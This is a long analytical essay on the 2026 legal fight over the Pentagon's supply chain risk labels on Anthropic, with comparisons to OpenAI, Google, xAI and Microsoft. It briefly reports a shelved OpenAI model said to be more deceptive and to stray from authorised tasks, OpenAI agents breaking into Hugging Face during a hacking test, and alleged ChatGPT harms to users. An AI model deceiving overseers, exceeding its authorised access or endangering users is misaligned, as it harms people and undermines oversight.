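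The majority also saw a court's job differently from Lin, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Bloomberg Government reported that at the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the supplier could be enough to justify the label. Lin would not accept distrust as a reason without examining its source, which she concluded was Anthropic's questions and public statements.

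### The government's best case

The government can make a good case without accusing Anthropic of planning sabotage. A military that builds a model into its systems comes to depend on it, and needs to know in advance what the model will do. Anthropic trains its models on its own principles and, by Michael's account, wanted a call before granting any exception to its terms. A supplier like that could cause trouble at a bad moment, even if everyone there acted in good faith. The D.C. Circuit's majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

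Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, similarly objected to a supplier that becomes embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, but the policy could still stop a lawful operation without any action by the company. The Pentagon is supposed to honour its contracts, and its lawyers would presumably advise against a use that a contract forbids.

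The same argument allows a more innocent reading of Michael's remarks about the press. If Amodei publishes an essay on the uses of AI he considers unacceptable, the Pentagon can treat it as evidence of what the next model may decline to do, without wanting to punish him for writing it. This reading would be more convincing if Michael had discussed what Anthropic's statements implied about Claude. Instead, he complained about the company using the talks for public relations, which is an objection to how it behaved.

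The majority also reasoned that examining every contractor's use of Claude would have brought "delay, expense, and uncertainty", so Hegseth chose "a clean break" and excluded Anthropic from all the Pentagon's contracts. That is a sensible reason to keep a product out of one department's supply chain, but it does not justify the wider measures. The government gave Lin no evidence that national security required those.

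### How far the rulings can be reconciled

The two rulings contradict each other much less than they appear to, because the courts reviewed different measures. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban, a secondary boycott and a label, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only one exclusion. A government can impose a broad ban in retaliation and still have an adequate reason for a narrower one.

The statutes also differ, as Calvert noted in April when the courts first disagreed. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit's majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under Section 3252's narrower definition.

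The material before the two courts also differed. Lin considered evidence outside the Pentagon's official file, including Sarah Heck's account of the February 24 meeting and Michael's email of March 4. The D.C. Circuit had a later decision to consider, Hegseth's refusal in June to lift the label after Anthropic submitted its objections.

The differences in law and evidence are large enough to explain the two rulings without assuming partisanship, though they don't remove the conflict entirely. Some readers will still suspect partisanship because Trump appointed both judges in the majority, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* described them as having leaned heavily toward national security concerns in the past.

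The remaining conflict is about the two labels. Lin treated Michael's memorandum as direct evidence that speech had motivated the government. The D.C. Circuit found no causal link to protected speech in a decision that drew on the same memorandum. Hegseth signed both documents on the same day, so it is hard to believe that he was retaliating when he signed one but not the other.

The Section 3252 label covers only national security systems, so it is narrower than the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld. If a refused contract term was enough to explain the broader exclusion, it should also have been enough to explain the narrower label. The difference in breadth therefore doesn't explain why the two courts reached different answers.

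The courts may have differed partly because of how the government argued the California case. Its lawyers agreed that Lin should consider the measures together, so she reviewed the Section 3252 label alongside a presidential order full of insults and a boycott that nobody would defend. She did not separately ask whether Hegseth would have signed the label if the company had refused quietly. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a single exclusion, which the refused contract term explained much more fully.

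### Punishment or purchasing

Even if the D.C. Circuit is right about the cause, Anthropic still lost Pentagon business because it kept two safety limits on how the military could use its model. Whether that counts as punishment depends on which of its losses one considers.

If the Pentagon had only ended the contract, that would have been an ordinary purchasing decision. Telling contractors to keep Claude out of what they make for the Pentagon is still fairly close to purchasing, because buyers often specify components.

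If the Pentagon had objected only to the conditions, however, it could have told contractors not to supply any AI model whose terms forbid lawful uses. That rule would have applied to every developer, and Anthropic could have complied by changing its terms. Hegseth instead declared Anthropic alone a risk to national security, which can damage its reputation even with customers who have no interest in its terms for military work.

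The government's motive would also be clearer if we knew whether it would drop the label once Anthropic signed. Hegseth's ultimatum and Michael's email suggest that an agreement could have ended the dispute. If so, the label was mainly a way to force Anthropic to agree. The government's lawyers said the risk would remain whatever the contract allowed. If they were right, Anthropic could not have removed the label by signing, and the label was either a precaution against tampering, for which the evidence is thin, or a penalty.

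In a passage of her dissent quoted by Bot Mutiny, Henderson wrote that Anthropic's likely replacement would have to "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". An ordinary customer can only threaten to stop buying from a supplier. The exclusion therefore seems to combine a purchasing decision with a penalty, the official finding that a company with an openly stated safety limit endangers the country.

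### Anthropic's request for a rehearing

In its petition of October 13, Anthropic challenged the D.C. Circuit's finding on motive. According to Bot Mutiny, it argued that the majority had found no evidence of retaliatory intent despite Hegseth's remarks about "sanctimonious rhetoric", "defective altruism" and "ideology". It also cited Lin's finding that speech had motivated the parallel label.

Hegseth's words are good evidence that he resented the way Anthropic talked, but weaker evidence that he would have spared a company that refused politely and in private, because he had threatened the label before he wrote them. They could still matter legally. If the full court accepts that criticism was a substantial factor, the government will have to prove that it would have excluded Anthropic anyway, and its best evidence would be the earlier ultimatum.

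Lin's finding does not bind the D.C. Circuit, and the judges already knew about it when they ruled. In *Anthropic touts district court win in appellate blacklisting fight*, Miller (2026) reported in early September that Anthropic wanted the appeals court to give weight to the California decision and that the government was urging it not to. The finding is most useful to Anthropic as a reason for the full court to look again at a memorandum that two sets of judges have read differently.

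Anthropic also complained that Hegseth had skipped advance notice by claiming urgency in "a single conclusory sentence". The lack of notice bears on motive as well as fairness, because if the Pentagon had heard Anthropic first, officials would have had to give their reasons before they had a lawsuit to defend. The majority considered any error harmless because Anthropic later made its objections and Hegseth rejected them. But by then he had publicly called the decision final, and he may have been less open to persuasion than he would have been in February.

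The petition also makes an argument that fits the evidence better than its argument about speech. Anthropic argued that the majority had given the defence secretary power over all contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's warning that the decision leaves US firms at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. This argument is compatible with the majority's account of why Hegseth acted, because it doesn't require proof that he resented anything Anthropic said.

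The First Amendment may not protect a bare refusal, so the argument depends mainly on the limits of the statute. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's words point to a different kind of threat. If the full court agrees, it could strike down the label without deciding why Hegseth applied it.

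## How other AI companies were treated

The government's treatment of Anthropic's rivals is also evidence about its motive. Between February and May 2026, xAI, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to let the Pentagon use their products on classified networks. OpenAI and Google said they opposed the same uses of AI that Anthropic had banned, and the Pentagon signed with them anyway.

### What can spoil the comparison

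A comparison company resembles the target but lacks the feature that officials may have been punishing. Suppose an imaginary firm, Larkfield, forbids mass surveillance in its contracts and loses its army contract. If a rival with an equally good model and no such ban keeps its contract, the ban starts to look like the reason. But if the rival has the same ban and keeps its contract, the ban alone can't explain Larkfield's loss.

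Much of what AI companies agreed with the Pentagon is secret. OpenAI published extracts from its contract, but most of what the public knows about Google's terms comes from unnamed sources. The companies also differ in what they sell and how they deliver it. Anthropic delivers a model that the Pentagon then runs outside the company's control, whereas OpenAI runs its models for the Pentagon in a cloud. Microsoft sells computing as well as AI, so the Pentagon has reasons to buy from it that are unrelated to usage limits.

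Political ties also make it harder to compare how the companies were treated. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, backed Donald Trump's 2024 campaign, while Dario Amodei told his staff that Anthropic was suffering partly because it had not supported Trump. The Pentagon's easy relations with xAI could reflect Musk's support for Trump as much as the contract.

Timing also complicates the comparison between Anthropic and other companies. Until late February, Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). When officials threatened to remove it, they needed a replacement and went back to OpenAI with what one source called "a new sense of urgency". That urgency may have led them to grant OpenAI terms they had just denied Anthropic. The companies that signed later had also seen what happened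 to Anthropic, so their consent doesn't show what they would have accepted otherwise.

### xAI and OpenAI

xAI, which makes the Grok model, signed before the Anthropic dispute came to a head. A defence official confirmed the agreement to Axios on February 23. xAI had accepted the all-lawful-uses clause, and officials insisted that Google and OpenAI would have to accept it too. The company did not respond to requests for comment, and its contract isn't public, so it is unclear whether any limits remain in the contract or the model.

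One source said OpenAI's talks were "not close" to a deal at that point. OpenAI announced its own agreement four days later, the same day Trump and Pete Hegseth announced their measures against Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes contract language that lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", so OpenAI did accept the clause. The document also lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two are very close to Anthropic's bans.

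OpenAI relies heavily on technical measures to enforce these red lines. It supplies its models only through the cloud, with a "safety stack" of filters and other software that it runs and updates itself. It refused to supply models without safety training, or to install them on equipment in the field, where they might control a weapon directly. OpenAI employees with security clearances work alongside the Pentagon's staff. OpenAI argued that these measures protected against misuse better than Anthropic's original contract had, because other developers had relaxed their models' safeguards for national security work and depended mainly on usage policies.

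OpenAI also publicly disagreed with the government. It said that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk and that it had told officials so. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to settle its dispute with Anthropic. These remarks were much milder than Amodei's, and OpenAI is not known to have been punished for them.

### What critics said about OpenAI's contract

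Critics objected that OpenAI's limits mostly follow the law, so they forbid little that the all-lawful-uses clause allows. The clause on autonomous weapons, for example, applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The limit might disappear if the Pentagon dropped that requirement from its policy and no law imposed it.

OpenAI responds that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. It cites a Pentagon directive on testing autonomous weapons by its date, January 25, 2023, but the sentence about human control gives no date for the policies it relies on. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examines whether a contract can lock in current law this way, and highlights the words "all lawful purposes, consistent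 with applicable law". *All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the deal, argues that contract law doesn't usually work as OpenAI hoped, and that the Pentagon can change many of the relevant rules whenever it likes.

The dispute about surveillance centers on data that the government can buy. Fortune (2026) reported that experts worry about large-scale analyses of Americans' data that are lawful under current statutes but feel much like mass surveillance. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* describes how the Defense Intelligence Agency bought databases of smartphone locations without a warrant. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the government needs a warrant to get such data from a phone company, but the agency decided that the ruling did not cover purchases. OpenAI's contract originally banned only "unconstrained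 monitoring" of Americans' private information. A civil-liberties lawyer would probably apply that phrase to bulk purchases of location data, but a Pentagon lawyer might not.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal, according to Fox News (2026). But Tech Policy Press inferred from Hegseth's attack on Anthropic that the Pentagon must think some mass surveillance is lawful, because the company wanted to ban mass domestic surveillance and the Pentagon insisted on every lawful use. That doesn't quite follow, since an official could consider something illegal and still resent a supplier for forbidding it.

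Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, approached Emil Michael at the Pentagon to rework the contract, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. On March 2, OpenAI published new language that forbids the Pentagon to "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with commercially bought data. Intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room to collect Americans' data while watching foreigners. On March 3, Axios reported that OpenAI and the Pentagon had not yet formally signed the deal.

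### What OpenAI's terms imply about the Pentagon's motive

If the law does let the Pentagon buy Americans' location data, then OpenAI's amendment forbids a lawful use. In a memorandum dated the same day as the amendment, Michael counted Anthropic's insistence on terms stricter than the law as a reason to exclude the company. The Pentagon may not have seen a contradiction. The new language begins with a statement that it is consistent with existing law, so officials could have read it as restating what the law already required. OpenAI had also accepted the general clause before asking for an exception, whereas Anthropic refused the clause from the start. The Pentagon may therefore have cared less about each limit than about who had the final say.

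Michael may have been willing to offer Anthropic something similar, since two days later he told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. That makes it harder to believe that the surveillance ban alone was intolerable.

OpenAI's safety stack also raises doubts about one of the Pentagon's stated fears. Michael had warned that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a war. OpenAI, by its own account, keeps "full discretion" over software that checks the Pentagon's incoming requests, so it is technically far better able than Anthropic to interrupt an operation. Yet in April, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, celebrated a ruling against Anthropic by writing that operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", Fox News reported.

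OpenAI claimed to have more technical power to interfere than Anthropic had, so that power cannot explain why Anthropic was treated differently. Officials may have trusted OpenAI not to use its controls against them, or those controls may restrict the Pentagon less than OpenAI's description suggests. The unpublished parts of the contract might settle this.

### Google, Microsoft and the May agreements

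Google amended its existing Pentagon contract in late April to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". It reportedly conceded more than OpenAI had. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), citing The Information, said Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

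Google signed a classified AI deal with the Pentagon after more than 560 employees had urged its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse one, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Management did not change its position, Fortune (2026) reported in May. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google said it was "proud" to support national security alongside other technology companies. A spokesperson said the company still believed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

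Google had nevertheless withdrawn in February from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms, following an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported, citing Bloomberg. It got its classified agreement about two months later, so the Pentagon evidently doesn't punish every company that declines a military project. But when a company withdraws from a contest, the Pentagon loses only one contestant, whereas a ban in a contract restricts how it can use a product it already depends on. The withdrawal also became public only in April, and it is unclear whether Google told the Pentagon about its ethical concerns.

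Microsoft's agreement became public on May 1, when the War Department's press release *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named the company as one of eight that had agreed to "lawful operational use" of their products. The others were SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the model developer Reflection, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Hegseth's January policy required the all-lawful-uses clause in every AI contract, so Microsoft probably accepted it, but the release doesn't include the contract's wording or mention any limits.

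The release praised American developers that "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities". DefenseScoop (2026) noted that the agreements followed the dispute with Anthropic, which was not among the eight companies that signed. The Pentagon also wanted to avoid depending on any single company, which would have been a sensible reason to sign so many even without the dispute.

Employees of two of these companies, OpenAI and Google, filed briefs supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the D.C. Circuit. TechNet and other trade groups argued in court that the government's actions threatened their members' First Amendment rights. The Pentagon announced its eight agreements the following week. This is only weak evidence that it tolerates criticism, because the criticism came from individual employees and trade groups, not the companies that signed.

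The table compares the five companies' positions in 2026.

| Company | Contractual limits | Model safeguards | Public criticism of the government | Support for regulation | Federal government's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Kept two bans and refused the all-lawful-uses clause | Trained refusals; no control after delivery | Strong, about military AI and surveillance | Yes | Two supply chain labels, an agency-wide ban and an order to contractors to boycott it |
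| OpenAI | Accepted the clause, with limits tied to law and an added surveillance term | Kept and runs them, by its own account | Mild; opposed Anthropic's label | Says it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies | Classified agreement |
| Google | Accepted the clause; reportedly has no veto over uses | Reportedly adjusts them at the government's request | Unknown | Unknown | Classified agreement |
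| xAI | Accepted the clause; other terms unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Classified agreement |
| Microsoft | Agreed to "lawful operational use"; other terms unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Classified agreement |

### Delayed models and federal control of access

AI companies also set limits unrelated to military contracts. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

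In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on November 30 that Anthropic would delay its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei said it could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also urged the federal government to adopt pauses in AI training.

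There is no public sign that federal officials penalised or praised either company for its delay. This is weak evidence in Anthropic's case, because only a few days had passed by early December. It is slightly stronger in OpenAI's, because more than two months had passed. OpenAI's case suggests that a company can withhold a model on safety grounds without provoking the government, at least if it has not promised that model to a government customer. Unlike a usage ban, a delay does not restrict what agencies can do with the models they already have.

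Federal officials were themselves restricting new models by then. *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in June the White House imposed an export ban that made Anthropic disable its newest models. By mid-July, the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon had not exempted it. The July controls make more sense as a response to what the new models could do than as a penalty for Anthropic's limits. The June ban could look like further punishment because it followed the supply chain labels, and the dispute might have influenced how officials treated Anthropic that month.

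### Lawsuits over too little safety

State governments have sued AI companies for allegedly having too few safeguards. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a July incident in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). OpenAI had earlier called the break-in a "warning shot".

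On October 14, a month before California's suit, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) describes their claim that the company misled the public about how safe the chatbot was, particularly for children. They allege that ChatGPT fed users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and in some conversations helped people towards suicide or violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. Florida, which has a Republican government, had filed a similar suit in June. California's government is Democratic, so the pressure for more safety comes from both parties.

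These suits differ from the measures against Anthropic in both their demands and their procedure. The states have to prove their allegations, and OpenAI can respond before a court orders it to pay or change anything. Hegseth, by contrast, announced Anthropic's label before having the risk assessment written.

OpenAI can loosen a model's safeguards for the Pentagon without loosening ChatGPT's, so military pressure to remove safeguards doesn't necessarily conflict with state pressure to have them. The two would conflict for a company that sold one model to everyone, because removing safeguards for a military customer could expose it to lawsuits from states whose residents use the same model.

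### Which trigger the comparison points to

Anthropic's refusal of the all-lawful-uses clause fits the evidence better than the other possible triggers. OpenAI and Google stated the same objections to surveillance and autonomous weapons, OpenAI said it had kept its model safeguards, and Google declined a drone project, yet both received classified agreements. Anthropic, the only company known to have refused the clause, did not receive one. This is consistent with the D.C. Circuit's account of the Pentagon's motive.

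However, Anthropic was also the only one of the five known to have campaigned publicly against the Pentagon's position while negotiating with it. None of the others is known to have refused the clause quietly, or to have signed it and then attacked the Pentagon as Amodei did. OpenAI comes closest to the second case because it publicly defended Anthropic, but it had just agreed to most of what the Pentagon wanted. The comparison therefore can't show whether Anthropic was treated differently because it refused the clause or because it criticised the Pentagon, and the two courts disagreed on that question.

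The sample is also tiny. If officials had picked one of these five companies to punish at random, they would have had a one-in-five chance of picking the only one that refused the clause. Including the four other companies in the May press release lowers the chance to one in nine, still well above the one in twenty that researchers often use as a threshold for statistical significance. The same arithmetic applies to anything else unique to Anthropic, such as its public criticism or its position as the only supplier of a model for classified systems. Adding more companies that signed would lower the odds of a coincidence but wouldn't show which of these differences mattered.

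## Whether supporting regulation, or criticism of any kind, draws punishment

Anthropic had campaigned for AI regulation long before it refused the Pentagon's contract term. If officials punished it for that campaign, the contract dispute was partly a pretext. Most of the evidence that they did consists of hostile remarks, which are much less serious than penalties.

Suppose the chief executive of Larkfield, the imaginary AI firm, testifies for a bill that would require safety tests. A minister might call the testimony hysterical, which is a public attack but not a penalty. The minister might also stop taking Larkfield's calls, which could do the firm serious harm, but officials can't meet everyone and rarely have to explain whom they choose. Or the ministry might ban Larkfield's product or revoke its export licence. Of these responses, only a formal penalty such as a ban or revocation is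 plainly retaliation, provided the testimony was the reason for it.

Officials and their allies attacked Anthropic's support for regulation mainly in October 2025 and September 2026. The government imposed its formal penalties on the company between those dates, during a dispute about military contracts.

### Anthropic's campaign and the officials' replies

In June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, Dario Amodei argued against it in the New York Times. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban. In September, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It became law the same month.

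On October 14, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, who had written of being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

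Regulatory capture happens when a company gets the government to write rules that favour it over its competitors. Sacks's argument was reasonable, because a large developer can afford lawyers and safety testers more easily than a start-up can, and different rules in every state add to the cost. But SB 53 is a poor example, because its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so nearly every start-up is exempt from them.

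Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan's (2025) *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* describes a rebuttal Amodei published a week later, which stressed the company's agreement with Vice President JD Vance. Sacks denied that the White House was targeting Anthropic and pointed out that it had recently approved Claude for use across the government. His answer was fair at the time, because Anthropic had lost nothing.

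Anthropic then began spending on elections, giving $20 million on February 12, 2026, to Public First Action, a political group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Pete Hegseth issued his ultimatum twelve days later. The Pentagon had been demanding the all-lawful-uses clause since the previous autumn, and neither Hegseth nor Donald Trump mentioned the donation when they announced the penalties, so the suspicious timing may be a coincidence.

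Anthropic campaigns so often that almost any government action against it in 2026 would have come within a few weeks of a speech, essay or donation, so timing is weak evidence that an action was punishment. Amodei published a long essay on AI's dangers in January, gave a newspaper interview in February, and published another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June. The June essay portrayed political institutions as very slow. The same month, the White House imposed the export ban that made Anthropic disable its newest models.

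The administration took formal action against AI regulation by targeting the states. In December 2025, Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that kept them. If officials mainly wanted to stop regulation, this was more direct than penalising a company that had supported one of the laws.

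### Amodei's leaked explanation

Amodei has made the most direct claim that Anthropic's support for regulation mattered. In a message to his staff that leaked in March, he listed that support as one of three reasons for the Pentagon's hostility. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the message in its August order but did not adopt this explanation.

Amodei was writing to employees rather than a judge, so he probably believed what he wrote, and he had spent nearly three months negotiating with Emil Michael. But he had no access to officials' conversations with one another, and he didn't say how much each reason had contributed. In early March he apologised for the message's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

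The Pentagon's case against Anthropic drew on things Amodei had published about AI policy, which gives the claim a little support. The record the government gave the court includes 88 pages of his January essay and 49 pages of his February interview, together more than half of the roughly 255 pages that precede the civilian agencies' documents. Michael's memorandum also cited "the public statements of Anthropic's CEO" as a reason for distrust.

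The file doesn't show which of his opinions bothered officials. The essay discusses surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two subjects of the contract dispute, so the Pentagon could have included it without caring what he thought of California's laws. The government compiled the file after Anthropic sued, and the file includes declarations from later in March, so a document's presence doesn't prove that anyone read it before Hegseth decided.

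Anthropic separately claimed that the government had retaliated against it for petitioning, a First Amendment right that includes lobbying for a law. Judge Rita Lin did not decide this claim or a claim of viewpoint discrimination, since she had already found retaliation for speech. Neither court has found that lobbying caused any of the penalties, and the D.C. Circuit ruled out Anthropic's support for regulation as the cause of the label it reviewed.

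### What Anthropic gained while it campaigned

Events in the summer of 2025 suggest that supporting regulation is not enough to bring a penalty. Claude was approved for sensitive unclassified work in the same month that Amodei's article appeared, and the Pentagon made a direct agreement with Anthropic in July.

Procurement staff may not read opinion pieces, and the senior officials who do may not have been involved in these approvals. The months after October are better evidence, because by then a White House adviser had publicly accused Anthropic of fear-mongering and senior officials almost certainly knew its views. Yet Michael spent the winter trying to reach an agreement with the company that would have given Claude a larger role in the military.

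At least one other AI leader has supported regulation without losing government business. In 2024, Elon Musk endorsed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that OpenAI opposed and Anthropic supported only with qualifications. His company xAI still received a classified agreement with the Pentagon. But Musk had spent heavily to get Trump elected, so officials may have overlooked a position they would have held against someone else.

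Musk seems to have faced no punishment for supporting an AI safety bill, but he did draw a threat by openly criticising the president. In June 2025 he attacked Trump's budget bill, which had nothing to do with AI safety, and within hours Trump suggested that the government could save money by ending Musk's contracts and subsidies. Trump did not carry out the threat, at least against xAI, which received a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million the following month.

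### Calls to slow AI down

In September 2026, several company leaders took the same position on AI safety within days of one another, which makes it possible to compare how officials treated them. Amodei said Anthropic and its competitors had to slow down. He promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and asked the government for an antitrust waiver so that rivals could cooperate on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk agreed the same day.

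Trump rejected the idea two days later. He said "we can put guardrails" but complained of "negative forces" "bringing up things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). His allies dismissed the industry's concerns as overblown or self-serving, according to Garekar (2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, suggested that someone had "orchestrated" an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which had helped start the debate (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

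Trump also criticised Amodei personally (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Slams Anthropic CEO Who Sounded Alarm About AI Threats*). About ten days later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described a memo circulating in the White House that linked Amodei to effective altruism, the charitable movement that Hegseth had mocked in February. The memo accused the movement of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of caring more about shrimp than families. A political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House wrote the memo, so it was not an official document. Amodei has said he is not a member of the movement.

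Trump's allies concentrated on Amodei, although Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also called for slowing down. Sources who spoke to Curi and Caputo attributed this to Amodei's politics and his focus on AI safety. Many people around Trump also thought that Anthropic employed too many Democrats and former Biden officials. Amodei's advocacy probably contributed, since he spoke first and has spoken about these risks more often than the others, but it doesn't explain the difference in treatment by itself.

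Amodei has also lost some access to the White House. When Anthropic staff asked months earlier about a meeting between him and Trump, White House officials advised against it because, one told Axios, "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. This is hardly a penalty, since Amodei had met senior White House officials in April, after the government imposed its penalties, to discuss the company's Mythos model.

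Despite the attacks, Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19 and raised $81 billion, the most any company has raised this way, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

On November 30, Amodei went further and described the laws he wanted. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would have to test powerful models, and evaluators with "employee-like access" would work inside AI companies. The laws would also block companies from training or deploying models that reached certain capability levels without matching safety improvements. He added that states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas, nearly the opposite of Trump's policy. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day, proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, as Lotz (2026)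 reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

Neither Lotz nor Ortutay quotes an official's reply, and no penalty had become public by December 5. Trump had already said in September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted this position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

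The lack of new penalties since September is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic isn't an ideal test. The Pentagon had already excluded it, so the government had less to take away. Lin's permanent injunction had also made it legally riskier to repeat the February measures. A company with military contracts and no history of conflict with the government would be a better test, and OpenAI is the obvious candidate.

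### Law firms, Harvard and the Associated Press

The Trump administration may punish prominent opponents whatever they criticize, so the subject of Anthropic's criticism may have hardly mattered. Calvert took this view, attributing the February announcements partly to Trump's "retributive proclivities". The administration's treatment of law firms, universities and journalists in 2025 is considerable evidence for this.

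In March and April 2025, Trump issued executive orders against five large law firms: Perkins Coie, Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. He objected to clients they had represented and lawyers they had employed. Perkins Coie had worked for Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, and WilmerHale had employed Robert Mueller, who led the investigation into Russian interference in that election. The orders told agencies to suspend the firms' security clearances and restrict their lawyers' access to federal buildings. Agencies also had to make contractors disclose any business with the firms, and to end contracts where they could. Like Hegseth's order to military contractors a year later, these contracting rules put pressure on the target through its customers.

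Paul Weiss reached a deal with Trump within a week, and Trump withdrew his order against the firm. Eight more firms made deals without waiting for orders against them. Together, the nine firms promised about $940 million in free legal work for causes the administration supported. The other four firms under orders sued, and four different trial judges in Washington struck down the orders in May and June 2025. A Republican president had appointed two of those judges.

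The government appealed to the D.C. Circuit. In March 2026 the Justice Department moved to drop the appeals, then reversed its decision a day later. The trial rulings do not settle the law, but Trump's motive is in little doubt, because his orders, which had nothing to do with AI, named the clients and lawyers he objected to.

Most of the Trump administration's critics in the legal profession went unpunished. More than 500 firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie in April 2025, and Trump issued only one more order against a law firm that year. He seems to have made examples of a few well-known firms rather than punishing everyone who opposed him. So it is hard to predict who will be next, and the fact that a critic has not been punished is not strong evidence that criticism is safe.

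Harvard's case resembles Anthropic's more closely, because it began with a list of demands. In April 2025, officials told the university to change how it hired staff and admitted students, and to let an outside party audit its departments for viewpoint diversity. Harvard's president publicly refused on April 14. Within hours, the government froze about $2.2 billion in research grants. Judge Allison Burroughs ruled in September 2025 that the freeze violated the First Amendment, and the government appealed. Columbia University, which gave in to many of the government's demands and agreed to pay more than $200 million, got most of its grants back.

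Harvard refused the government's demands and criticised it in the same statement, as Amodei did, so the timing of the funding freeze can't show which of the two provoked it. Columbia's experience suggests that giving in could end the penalty. But many of the demands on Harvard concerned what people there taught and thought, so refusing them was itself close to speech. Declining to let an army use a product for surveillance is less clearly speech.

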